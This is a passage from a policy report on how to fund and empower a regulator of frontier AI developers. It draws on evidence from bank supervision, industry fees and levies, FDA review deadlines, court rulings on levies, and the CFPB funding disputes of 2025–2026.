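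These results cannot show that bigger budgets cause bigger markets. A country with a large stock market has more investors who want protection and more reason to pay for it, and Jackson and Roe believe that causation runs in both directions. Market size is also only loosely related to whether companies obey the rules. Jackson and Roe found no close link between resources and market efficiency or stability. The results also do not show that legal powers are unimportant. Two leading indices of formal powers were slightly negatively correlated, so the weak results for powers may partly reflect how hard they are to measure.

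### Evidence from bank supervision

Studies of bank supervision come closer to isolating cause. Supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison can make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by using the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, whose boundaries have stayed the same since 1913 although the banking industry has moved around a great deal. Supervisors in each district pay special attention to its largest banks, so a medium-sized bank gets more attention in a district of small banks than in a district of large ones.

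Time records from 2006 to 2014 confirmed that banks near the top of their district received at least twice as many supervisory hours as similar banks elsewhere. Hirtle and colleagues then matched each top bank with two similar banks from other districts, using data from 1991 to 2014. The share of loans on which borrowers had fallen behind was 25% lower at the top banks, though the difference was only weakly significant. The top banks' earnings were about 40% less volatile. These banks were no less profitable and grew no more slowly, and their advantage was greatest in downturns.

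The matching cannot rule out every other explanation. The biggest bank in a region might have commercial advantages that the researchers could not fully measure, and these might make it safer whatever its supervisors do. The study also does not show which of the supervisors' actions helped. The comparison leaves out the largest American banks because no lower-ranked bank in another district is comparable to them. All three researchers worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks.

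Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, asked what happens when supervisors must divide a fixed number of hours among many banks. In their model, supervisors try to minimise the risk of distress across all the banks in their district, giving some banks more weight than others. The data cover about 770 bank holding companies (firms that own banks) between 1998 and 2014. To separate the effect of supervision from that of existing risk, Eisenbach and colleagues used three sources of variation in hours: how much work other banks in the district required, whether a bank was among the district's largest, and whether a small, sound bank had already had its periodic examination the year before.

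Doubling the hours supervisors spent on a bank cut its chance of severe stress in the following year by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. Severe stress meant failure or one of the two worst supervisory ratings. For banks that already had those ratings, the estimated reduction was 8 points. A bank that was 10% larger needed only about 6% more supervisory resources, which indicates economies of scale.

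The Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half after the 2007–09 financial crisis. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that distress would have been about 10% lower during the crisis and its immediate aftermath if the Fed had had its 2014 staff in 2007. Even with more staff overall, supervisors shifted time from small banks to large ones. Hours at banks with assets below $10 billion fell by more than 20%, after adjusting for size and risk. The researchers estimate that this shift made large banks safer but raised average risk across all banks. It may still have been sensible, because a large bank's failure does more damage to the economy.

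The estimates for individual banks are more reliable than the estimates of what would have happened with extra staff, which also depend on the model being right about how supervisors would have used them. Both assume that a busy year at neighbouring banks affects a bank only through its supervisors' time. A regional recession could violate that assumption, although the researchers adjusted for each bank's current rating. Supervisors also assign the ratings that help define severe stress, but the study found similarly large effects on actual failures and low profits.

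Other researchers have relied on size thresholds for certain reviews or on a bank's distance from its supervisor's office, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Hirtle and colleagues report that in studies of office closures, banks became riskier and less profitable after nearby supervisors left.

For an AI regulator, the main limitation of the bank supervision studies is that the supervisors already had strong powers. They could start with a confidential warning and move on to fines or limits on a bank's growth and dividends. The studies therefore measure what extra staff time adds to strong powers, and show little about what it would add at an office that companies can ignore.

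### How lawmakers narrow a mandate through the budget

Lawmakers who want a regulator to do less can cut its budget without changing its legal powers. In the invented example, a cut that reduces inspections from six to four makes skipping the test profitable again, even though the duty and the fine stay the same. Cutting the budget can be easier than repealing the law, because legislators who would not vote openly to let AI companies skip safety tests may still vote for a spending bill that gives the regulator less money.

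Regulators often lose funding when the industry they oversee is doing well. Jackson and Roe report that Congress cut the SEC's funding during the stock-market boom of the 1990s and raised it after the accounting scandal at Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. They believe this pattern is common around the world. It leaves a regulator short of staff while problems are building, and the new money comes too late to prevent the scandal that prompted it. Eisenbach and colleagues found a similar delay at the Federal Reserve, which added supervisors too slowly to keep up with sudden growth in the size and risk of the banks it oversaw.

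A spending ban is more precise than a budget cut. Suppose a regulator may inspect any frontier model, but a spending law bars it from spending money to inspect models that a company uses only internally. The chance that an inspection will detect a breach in such a model then falls to zero, so the expected fine from inspections is also zero, however large the fine. A ban in a yearly spending law normally lapses with that law, so its supporters have to get it renewed each year.

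Lawmakers can also steer a regulator with an earmark, which reserves part of its budget for a particular purpose. If Congress gave an AI regulator $10 million and reserved $6 million for testing foreign models, only $4 million would be left for everything else, including inspections of American developers. An earmark can also protect work that officials would otherwise neglect, but only if it sets a minimum amount to spend on that work. CAISI's allocation for 2026 sets only a maximum.

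Control through the annual budget has a legitimate purpose, because it is one of the few ways elected representatives can quickly restrain an agency that goes beyond what they intended. Congress gave up this control when it funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau outside annual appropriations.

General cuts can also leave legislators with less control over a regulator. In Huber and McCarty's model, an agency with less capacity makes larger errors and has less incentive to follow the law. A legislature that cuts a regulator's budget because it dislikes the regulator's decisions may therefore get fewer decisions, but those could be further from what it wanted.

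## Charging AI developers for their own oversight

Lawmakers can fund an AI regulator well without taxpayers' money by charging the developers. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that developers should pay because they create the risks, profit from the products and know more about the dangers than others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also argues for a tax on the AI sector, which would give oversight a steady source of revenue. The revenue would be less steady if few companies paid, and there are only a handful at the frontier. A regulator may also go easy on the companies that fund it.

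### What the charge pays for

The simplest charge is a user fee for each evaluation, but it would not raise much. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, estimated that an international body could collect about $10 million a year by auditing about 45 companies at around $200,000 each. At that price, auditing each of the five to ten American frontier developers that Ball and Ramakrishnan counted once a year would raise only $1 million to $2 million. Even if each developer were audited five times a year, the fees would total no more than CAISI's current budget.

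Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory pooled fund with five accounts. One pays for evaluations of particular systems. Another is a protected reserve for repeat tests and responses to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto spending from it. The other three cover research and training, public reporting, and administration. The proposal is for a system in which government-approved private bodies carry out the evaluations, but a public regulator would need much the same accounts. A levy on developers can fund all five, whereas evaluation fees cover little beyond the evaluations themselves.

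### Dividing the bill

The base of an assessment is the quantity that determines each company's share of the regulator's budget. Suppose a regulator has a budget of $100 million and oversees three firms. Firm A has a yearly revenue of $70 billion, Firm B $65 billion and Firm C $1 billion. A accounts for 40% of the three firms' training compute, B for 35% and C, a young company that has trained a large model but sold little, for 25%. A has released five models, B four and C one. C's safety records are disorganized, so the regulator's staff spend 40% of their hours on it and 30% on each of the others.

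| Base | Firm A pays | Firm B pays | Firm C pays | C's bill as a share of its revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | 3.3% |
| Revenue | $51.5 million | $47.8 million | $0.7 million | 0.07% |
| Training compute | $40 million | $35 million | $25 million | 2.5% |
| Number of models | $50 million | $40 million | $10 million | 1% |
| Hours of review | $30 million | $30 million | $40 million | 4% |

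Equal shares are easy to calculate but could drive C out of the market, while A and B would each pay only about 0.05% of their revenue. Charging by revenue would take the same 0.07% from each developer. This reflects ability to pay but not risk, so C would contribute almost nothing even if it had the most dangerous model of the three.

Compute is closer to what the regulator worries about. However, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that companies can carry out frontier training runs only once or twice a year. A company's bill could therefore rise sharply in a year with a big run and fall sharply in the next. A charge that starts at a fixed compute threshold also rewards developers for training just below it. A charge per model lets a developer save money by releasing one large system instead of several specialised ones.

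Charging developers by the hour for reviews matches the bill to the regulator's actual costs and gives them a reason to keep their records in order. But it also makes reporting a problem expensive, because a company that does so will receive more visits and have to pay for them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest charging by bands of expected workload, set in advance, with a sliding scale for company size, so that a single awkward disclosure does not immediately raise the bill.

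Ofcom, the British communications regulator, bases its online safety fees on revenue. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, providers of services such as social networks and search engines pay if their qualifying worldwide revenue is at least £250 million, unless they earn less than £10 million from British users. Ofcom charges them all the same percentage of that revenue, aiming to cover only its online safety costs. It spent several years preparing before any provider paid a fee, and the Act lets it recover that early spending through additional charges. A new AI regulator would also have to hire staff before it could bill developers.

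Qualifying revenue includes only revenue from the regulated parts of a service. An AI levy would need a similar rule, because some frontier developers belong to groups that earn most of their money from other businesses. The rule would be hard to apply, because a search company that builds its model into every product could defend very different figures for its AI revenue. Using the whole group's revenue would avoid disputes over this figure, but it would charge a diversified company far more than a specialist AI developer with the same model.

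Floors and caps change the result. With a floor of $2 million, C would pay $2 million, and A and B would divide the other $98 million. A cap protects a company from an unaffordable bill, but lawmakers have to decide who pays the difference. They can spread it over the other companies, take it from a reserve or leave it to taxpayers. If they do none of these, the cap reduces the regulator's budget.

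### Who approves the total and who keeps the surplus

The regulator's total budget has to be set separately from the formula that divides it among developers. A regulator that sets its own budget can respond quickly to new work but has less reason to economise. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a publicly accountable body approve the budget and the fees, and that independent auditors check the accounts every year. They take this from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies and whose budget the SEC approves.

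Outside approval also protects the companies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that a regulator with great power over AI laboratories could retaliate against those that fall out of political favour. A regulator free to set each company's bill could easily do this by charging those companies more. A published formula for each company's share of the total removes most of that discretion, even if the total changes every year.

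Suppose the regulator spends $90 million of its $100 million. If it refunds the rest in proportion to revenue, A gets back about $5.1 million, so A gains whenever the regulator does less. If the regulator keeps the unspent money, it has an incentive to overcharge. One compromise is to let it build a reserve up to a fixed limit and subtract any excess from the next year's bills. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to specify in advance how to handle refunds, unused balances, refilling reserves and company insolvencies.

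### When two companies pay nearly everything

Under the revenue base, A and B together pay more than 99% of the budget. If B leaves the market, A's bill rises from $51.5 million to $98.6 million and C's from $0.7 million to $1.4 million. The same would happen if B stayed in the country but stopped developing frontier models and fell below the threshold. If A bought B, the merged company would pay $99.3 million, although the regulator would have the same number of models to examine.

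This gives the large firms leverage. If A disputes its bill in court and withholds the money for three months, the regulator loses nearly $13 million, and since most of its costs are salaries, it may have to stop hiring. B can hint that strict rules would make it give up frontier work, which would remove almost half the budget. A would have to cover that loss, so it also has a reason to support B's demands. C has little such leverage when fees are based on revenue, but it would have as much as the others if all three paid equal shares.

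A compulsory charge is still safer than a voluntary contribution, because a company cannot reduce its payment when it dislikes a finding. Meta funds the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its decisions on users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) makes the same objection to company money that passes through foundations or donor-advised funds, and to concentrated funding from any source, including a government. A levy does not remove the influence a company gains by supplying half of the budget.

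Limits on each contributor's share are a common remedy in international organisations. Curl describes proposals to require a minimum number of donors for each project and to cap any one donor's share. Neither rule works well when only three firms pay. If no firm could provide more than 25% of the budget, the levy would raise at most $75 million.

Other remedies suit a small industry better. Companies can pay a year in advance, and the regulator can keep a reserve. A reserve of $48 million could cover B's payments for a year while lawmakers decided what to do. A departing company could owe one more year's charge, based on its last full year of revenue. Payment could also be a condition of getting something the company needs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the latest AI chips conditional on taking part in a regulatory scheme, and the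 condition could include paying for the scheme.

Lawmakers can also bring in more payers. Kalkar and colleagues expect businesses that adopt AI to contribute eventually, and a levy could also apply to companies that sell computing power. Alternatively, taxpayers could cover part of the cost. If they paid $60 million and the levy raised $40 million, A would provide about $20.6 million, roughly a fifth of the regulator's budget instead of half. However, the regulator would then depend on the legislature for $60 million.

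### Whether fees make supervisors lenient

The best-known evidence comes from American banking, where a rule requires state and federal supervisors to take turns examining the same state-chartered bank, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared their ratings. The timetable doesn't depend on the bank's condition, so a consistent difference in ratings must come from the examiners. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners more often raised them again.

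The leniency seems to have mattered. According to a 2013 manuscript of the study, states with softer supervisors had more bank failures. A bank was 40% more likely to end up in severe distress when the gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger. Both findings are correlations, but they make it less likely that the federal examiners were simply too harsh.

State supervisors depend on assessments from banks for funding, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the two federal agencies in the comparison, don't charge for these examinations. This difference may explain the state supervisors' leniency, but Agarwal and colleagues couldn't test that directly because they had no data on the fees each bank paid. They used size as a proxy, since larger banks pay more, and found that state supervisors' relative leniency was about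 30% greater for a bank one standard deviation larger. This is consistent with supervisors protecting their income, but large banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily switch to another regulator, which could also explain the result.

Other explanations had stronger support. State supervisors were about 50% more lenient, relative to federal ones, when local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, which suggests that they were trying to protect the local economy. States that spent more on training examiners, or had more experienced ones, were closer to the federal standard. There was less evidence for regulatory capture. States whose examiners often moved to jobs in finance were stricter, the opposite of what one would expect if examiners were trying to please future employers. A 2012 draft had said that capture could explain some of the differences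 between states, but the 2013 manuscript found no support for corruption as the cause.

State supervisors objected to some of the data and to two of the four researchers working in the Federal Reserve system, according to a press article on Sumit Agarwal's website. The affiliation is a fair reason for caution, but it does not explain why the results varied with unemployment and training.

Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela tested the effect of fees more directly in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*. They used kinks in bank regulators' fee schedules, the points where the charge on an extra dollar of assets changes. Banks on either side of a kink are similar in size, but the regulator earns different amounts of additional fee income from their growth. They reported that supervisors were more lenient towards banks that generated more fees, and that those banks took more risk. This is the closest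 thing to direct evidence for the payer-bias claim, but it has not been published in a journal. Manela's *Working papers* page still listed it under "Not so working papers" in August 2025.

European bank supervision suggests that charging fees does not necessarily make a regulator lenient. *Supranational supervision* studied the transfer of large banks from national supervisors to a central European one, which charges the banks it oversees. The national supervisors had given larger banks preferential treatment. The central supervisor ended this, requiring banks to hold more capital against loans to the same borrowers. Its distance from local interests apparently mattered more than who paid it, though it also lost some of the information in banks' own risk models.

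Comparisons between countries don't settle the matter either. Masciandaro, Nieto and Prast (2007) found in *Who Pays for Banking Supervision?* that central banks more often supervise with public money, while separate financial authorities more often charge a levy. Differences between publicly funded and levy-funded supervisors could therefore reflect the type of institution rather than the funding. Evidence on AI is even scarcer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) expects auditors to be more independent when they are paid through industry-wide levies or regulator-run pools than when the company they audit pays them directly, but it acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well such arrangements work.

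### When companies can choose their regulator

American banks could often choose which regulator to pay, unlike a company with a monopoly regulator. *Challenges to the Dual Banking System* (Blair and Kushmeider, 2006) explains that a national bank pays the OCC for its supervision, while a state bank pays only its state, even though a federal agency also examines it at no charge. A national charter therefore usually cost more than a state charter for a bank of the same size. A bank could lower its fees by switching charters, and its old regulator would lose the income.

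The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings banks, had a more concentrated version of the same problem. *How Low Can You Go?* (Chopra, 2012) describes how the OTS and the OCC were funded entirely by fees from banks, some of which could choose their main regulator. The largest bank the OTS supervised was Washington Mutual, a $300 billion savings bank that provided 12% to 15% of its revenue, according to a Senate investigation. Agarwal and colleagues cite a congressional finding that late and inconsistent action by the OTS and the FDIC contributed to the bank's collapse in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the OTS soon afterwards and moved most of its work to the OCC.

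Washington Mutual's failure alone cannot show that the fees caused the delay, but the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) would have lost far more fee income if that bank had left than if a typical one had. In the worked example, developer A pays 51% of the AI regulator's budget, more than three times the share of the OTS's budget that Washington Mutual paid. Unlike Washington Mutual, A cannot easily switch to a softer supervisor unless lawmakers create one.

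Henderson and Tung (2012), in *Reverse Regulatory Arbitrage*, call banks' choice of regulator before the financial crisis a race to the bottom. They propose that examiners instead bid at auction for the banks they will supervise, and earn more if those banks stay sound. There are too few frontier AI developers for a competitive auction. A simpler safeguard is to give one regulator jurisdiction over every developer that sells in the country, and to set the charge by law so that no agency can attract developers by lowering it.

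Regulators that set their own rates still change them. The OCC reduced its assessments in September 2025 and kept the lower rates for 2026, as Regulatory Report noted. A cut can reflect lower costs, but it also works as a discount when companies can choose their regulator.

### When the money comes with a deadline

Drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review new medicines since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Kalkar and colleagues offer this as a model for AI, because companies cover the cost while a public agency decides whether the product is safe. But the FDA also promised to meet targets for review speed. It negotiates new targets with the industry before Congress renews the fees every five years, so the companies have a say in the reviews they pay for.

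In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before one of these deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were about five and a half times higher for the pre-deadline approvals. Because withdrawals are rare, the margin of error ran from about 1.3 to 28 times. FDA staff also disputed the data. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that these drugs had more safety problems afterwards.

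The comparison is about timing, and both groups included drugs whose makers had paid fees, so it cannot show that the fees themselves made reviewers lenient. Deadlines are also much older than fees. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that a 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. Lawmakers could impose the same deadlines on a taxpayer-funded agency.

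Faster reviews have large benefits too. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that quicker access to drugs under the fee law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the harm from drugs later withdrawn was 56,000 years. The results depend on how the researchers converted economic gains into years of life, but they show why patients as well as companies wanted faster reviews. The fees also paid for more reviewers, which can speed up reviews without making them less careful.

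An AI regulator could charge developers without accepting the same kind of deadline. If a developer owes the charge regardless of the result or how long the evaluation takes, the regulator loses no revenue by asking for another test. Developers still need some protection against endless evaluations, so the law could set a target date and let staff extend it if they publish their reasons. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from earning more for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

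### Lobbying over public money

If taxpayers fund the regulator, a company cannot threaten to withhold a fee, but it can still ask legislators to cut the regulator's appropriation. *Bank Lobbying* (Igan and Lambert, 2019) reviewed research on American banks and concluded that the findings were consistent with regulatory capture, with lobbying reducing support for tighter rules and enforcement.

In Agarwal and colleagues' study of state bank supervisors, examiners were more lenient in states where the legislature helped control the supervisor's funds. Agarwal and colleagues thought this might reflect pressure from banks. The link disappeared when they controlled for all their other variables, so it is weak evidence, but it gives some reason not to assume that legislative control of funding makes supervisors independent of industry.

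A levy with a fixed formula gives large payers influence over the regulator, while an annual vote on its funding gives influence to anyone who can persuade legislators, including consumer groups and the companies' opponents. Evidence from banking suggests that lawmakers have more reason to worry about companies choosing their regulator, or one company providing most of its money, than about industry funding itself.

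### Legal limits on a levy

The European Union already charges technology companies for supervision under its Digital Services Act. The European Commission bills online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each provider's share depends on how many users it has. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous year, so one that makes a loss pays nothing. Meta objected that this leaves profitable companies to pay a disproportionate amount.

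The same cap would hardly work for AI. Raising $100 million at 0.05% of net income would take $200 billion in profits, more than the combined revenue of the three firms in the worked example. A developer that spent all its revenue on training new models would owe nothing, however large its sales.

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees in court, and the EU's General Court ruled for both on 10 September 2025. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the same decisions that billed the companies. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the Commission adopts under powers in the statute and that the European Parliament or the member states can block. It annulled the decisions but maintained their effects for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the procedure. The rulings left the statutory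 fee intact. An AI levy based on compute or users would likewise need as firm a legal basis for its method of measurement as for the charge itself.

An American agency cannot impose a general levy on its own initiative. A 1952 law lets agencies charge for services, but in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974) the Supreme Court read the law to allow charges only for the value of a service to the company that receives it. A charge for the general cost of overseeing AI would therefore need its own statute.

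Congress has a lot of freedom in designing fees that charge companies for their own oversight. *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989) concerned a law that required the Secretary of Transportation to charge pipeline companies for the cost of safety regulation. The Secretary could base the fees on the length of a company's pipelines, the volume they carried, its revenue or a combination. A pipeline company argued that Congress had handed over its power to tax. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It held that even if the fees were taxes, Congress needed only to provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, as it must when it delegates any other power. The statute limited who would pay and what the money was for, and it capped total fees at 105% of the amount Congress had appropriated for the programme.

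In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a charge for which Congress had set no numerical cap. Telephone companies pay a share of their revenue into a fund that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adjusts the rate every quarter. The Court held that the law was specific enough because it described what the fund should pay for and allowed the FCC to raise only what was sufficient for those purposes. An AI statute that let a regulator collect whatever it considered useful for "AI safety" would be easier to challenge in court than one that listed the regulator's tasks and limited the charge to their cost.

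The challengers also objected that a private company calculates how much the telephone fund needs. The court accepted the arrangement because the FCC makes the final decision and the company only advises it. Congress could therefore let a separate fund administrator, like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose, calculate each AI developer's bill, as long as a public agency kept control of the amount.

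## How financial regulators combine powers and funding

American financial regulators have broadly similar legal powers but are funded differently, so comparing four of them shows what each kind of funding leads to. The OCC, the SEC, the CFTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees loans and other financial products sold to the public, can all write rules, demand records and penalise companies.

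### The OCC and the banks that pay for it

Congress created the OCC in 1863 to charter and supervise national banks. A company still needs the OCC's permission to open one, and OCC examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. If they find a problem, the OCC can order the bank to correct it, fine the bank, remove its managers, or close the bank if it is failing.

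Federal law also lets the head of the OCC charge banks whatever the office needs for this work. Each bank pays twice a year according to its assets, at a rate that falls as the bank grows. A bank with a poor rating also pays a surcharge that can double the fee on part of its assets. The surcharge gives the OCC a small financial reason to rate banks harshly, which may offset some of the leniency that researchers suspect in fee-funded supervisors.

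In 2023 the OCC spent about $1.2 billion and employed about 3,500 people to supervise roughly 1,100 banks. It can operate without a spending law from Congress, so it kept examining banks when the lack of one closed much of the federal government for 43 days in autumn 2025. Steady funding also lets the OCC act against large banks. In October 2024 it fined TD Bank $450 million for failing to prevent money laundering and barred the company's two American retail banks from growing.

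### The SEC's fees and the vote of Congress

The SEC, which dates from 1934, writes disclosure rules for public companies, examines brokers and investment advisers, and sues those who break securities law. Stock exchanges pay it a small fee on the value of shares sold and pass the cost on to traders. The SEC must set the rate so that the fees raise the amount Congress has appropriated for the year. If Congress appropriates $2.1 billion and the SEC expects sales of $100 trillion, the rate is $21 per million dollars of sales. In May 2025 the SEC cut the rate to zero for the rest of the fiscal year because it had already collected enough.

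Cutting the SEC's budget therefore lowers the fee but saves taxpayers nothing. Yet Congress has often given the SEC less than it asked for, and in 2014 the SEC could examine only about a tenth of the investment advisers it oversaw. During the 2025 shutdown, the SEC furloughed more than 90% of its staff because, unlike the OCC, it needs an appropriation to keep working.

Congress has also used spending laws to narrow the SEC's mandate. The law for 2016 barred the SEC from finalising any rule requiring companies to disclose their political donations, and Congress kept renewing the ban.

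The SEC's one exception to the yearly vote is a reserve fund, from which it has been able to spend up to $100 million a year since 2010. It fills the fund with fees that companies pay to register new securities, and it only has to notify Congress when it uses the money. An AI regulator could use a similar reserve to respond to an accident in the middle of a budget year, while lawmakers kept control of its ordinary spending.

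### The CFTC's new mandate over swaps

Congress votes each year on how much taxpayer money the CFTC gets. Until 2010, the agency mainly oversaw futures, which are standard contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. That year the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's response to the 2007–09 financial crisis, made it responsible for most swaps as well. In a swap, two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. Banks had mostly traded swaps privately, with little oversight.

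| | Fiscal 2010 | Fiscal 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| **Main duties** | Oversee futures exchanges, clearing houses and brokers; police manipulation | The same, plus register swap dealers, supervise trading platforms and data stores, and require central clearing of standard swaps |
| **Face value of the markets** | About $40 trillion | About $340 trillion |
| **Budget** | $169 million | $215 million |
| **Staff** | About 600 | About 650 |

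A swap's face value greatly overstates the money at risk, because the parties exchange only payments calculated from that value. But the number of firms, contracts and rules also grew much faster than the budget. For fiscal 2012 the administration asked for $308 million, and Congress granted $205 million.

By 2014 the CFTC had written most of the rules that the Act required, and about 100 swap dealers had registered. That year it won orders for more than $3 billion in penalties and repayments, about 15 times its budget, though it could not keep the penalties. But it relied on a private self-regulatory body to check dealers' applications, and its chairmen repeatedly told Congress that they had too few people to examine firms. The penalty total also does not measure wrongdoing that nobody investigated.

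Several presidents have proposed funding the CFTC through industry fees, but Congress has never agreed. The best opportunity was probably in 2010, when banks needed a new legal framework for swaps and lawmakers could have included a fee in it.

### The CFPB's design and the 2024 ruling

The Dodd-Frank Act also created the CFPB and gave it the most protected funding of the four. Each quarter the director asks the Federal Reserve for the amount "reasonably necessary" for the bureau's work, and the Fed must pay it, up to a cap. The cap was originally 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Congress chose this design so that lenders could not weaken the bureau by lobbying the committees that write spending bills.

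The Act also allowed the president to dismiss the director only for a cause such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2020, so a president could then dismiss without cause the person who decided how much money to request.

A trade group for payday lenders challenged the CFPB's funding, citing the constitutional rule that money may leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by seven votes to two. It held that an appropriation is a law that authorises spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. Congress does not have to fix the exact sum or vote again every year. Under this ruling, Congress could fund an AI regulator in the same way.

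Congress could still cut the bureau's protected funding, but it had to pass a new law to do so and could not simply fail to pass a spending bill. GAO describes how a budget law signed on 4 July 2025 reduced the bureau's cap, which Orrick (2026) puts at 6.5% of the Fed's operating expenses. For 2025, the cap was about $446 million instead of $823 million.

### The refusal to ask for money

The greater threat came from inside the bureau. On 7 February 2025 the president made his budget director, Russell Vought, its acting head, according to the inspector general for the Fed and the bureau (Federal Reserve OIG, 2026). Banking Dive reports that Vought almost immediately told the Fed the bureau would take no money for the next quarter, saying its balance of $711.6 million was excessive. The new leadership stopped work, closed examinations and dismissed staff. In March, federal judge Amy Berman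 Jackson blocked mass layoffs.

In November 2025 the Justice Department supplied a legal argument for cutting off the bureau's funding altogether. The statute funds the bureau from the Fed's "combined earnings", which the department concluded means profits, not revenue. The Fed had started losing money in September 2022, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal Judge Rules CFPB Must Continue to Ask Federal Reserve for Funds* (2026) explains, so on this reading it had no earnings for the bureau to request. Vought declined to ask, and government lawyers told the court that the bureau would run out of money early in 2026.

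Jackson rejected the argument on 30 December. The bureau had drawn its money without difficulty throughout the Fed's loss-making years, and the Fed was still willing to pay. She also pointed to Vought's October prediction that he would close the bureau within two or three months, according to Sneed (2025), in *Judge rebuffs Trump administration’s latest attempt to shut down consumer protection watchdog*.

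Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) defends the profits reading, arguing that letting the bureau draw on the Fed's gross revenue creates a serious problem under the Constitution's appropriations rule. The Supreme Court did not settle the meaning of "earnings" in 2024. But a California judge also rejected the profits reading in March 2026 and permanently barred the bureau from relying on it, as Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026) reports.

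The third and furthest-reaching ruling came on 25 September 2026, when a federal judge in Oregon decided a case brought by 22 states and the District of Columbia. She held that the director has a legal duty to request funds and that "earnings" means everything the Fed takes in before expenses. She also found that Vought had violated the separation of powers through "the frustration of a lawful appropriations system devised by Congress", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought*. Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) notes that this was the first of the three rulings to rest on constitutional grounds.

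### The bureau at the end of 2026

The CFPB has money again, but it does much less than it used to. Under Jackson's order, Vought requested $145 million in January 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US CFPB Asks $145M From Fed To Carry Out Its Authorities*, 2026). At the end of March he requested $75.8 million (CFPB, *Notice* to the Oregon court, 2026). Vought's term as acting director ended on 1 August, when Mark Paoletta replaced him. In September a Senate committee voted 13 to 11 to advance Brian Johnson's nomination as permanent director (Mondaq, *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson’s Nomination To Lead CFPB*, 2026). The Oregon case was still open in October.

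Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* (2026) cites GAO's figures on the effects. The CFPB's staff fell from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026. The bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It used to start about 29 enforcement actions a year, but between April 2025 and October 2026 it started one, which ended in a $1 fine. The leadership wants to cut staff to 556. In June 2026 an appeals court declined to let the bureau immediately lay off about half its remaining workforce and sent the plan to a district judge, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*.

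The bureau describes these changes as new priorities. In its report to Congress, summarised in National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026), it says that it now concentrates on fraud with identifiable victims and prefers companies to fix problems voluntarily. An elected president is entitled to change a regulator's priorities within the law, and no funding source can prevent that.

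The case shows that protected funding can keep legislators from cutting a regulator's budget in the yearly vote, but it does not protect the regulator from a head who declines to use the funding. The courts made the bureau's head ask for money, but the statute still leaves the amount largely to the head's judgement. For an AI regulator, Congress could partly solve this problem by fixing a minimum sum in law and having developers pay it on a set date, without any request from the head. The head could still leave the money unspent unless the law also set duties that a court could enforce, such as examining every frontier developer once a year.

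### Trump v. Slaughter and independent commissions

Lawmakers could once also protect a regulator from the president by placing it under a commission whose members served fixed terms and could be dismissed only for good cause. The Supreme Court largely ended this option in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), over policy differences, although the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court held, six to three, that this restriction was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld it.

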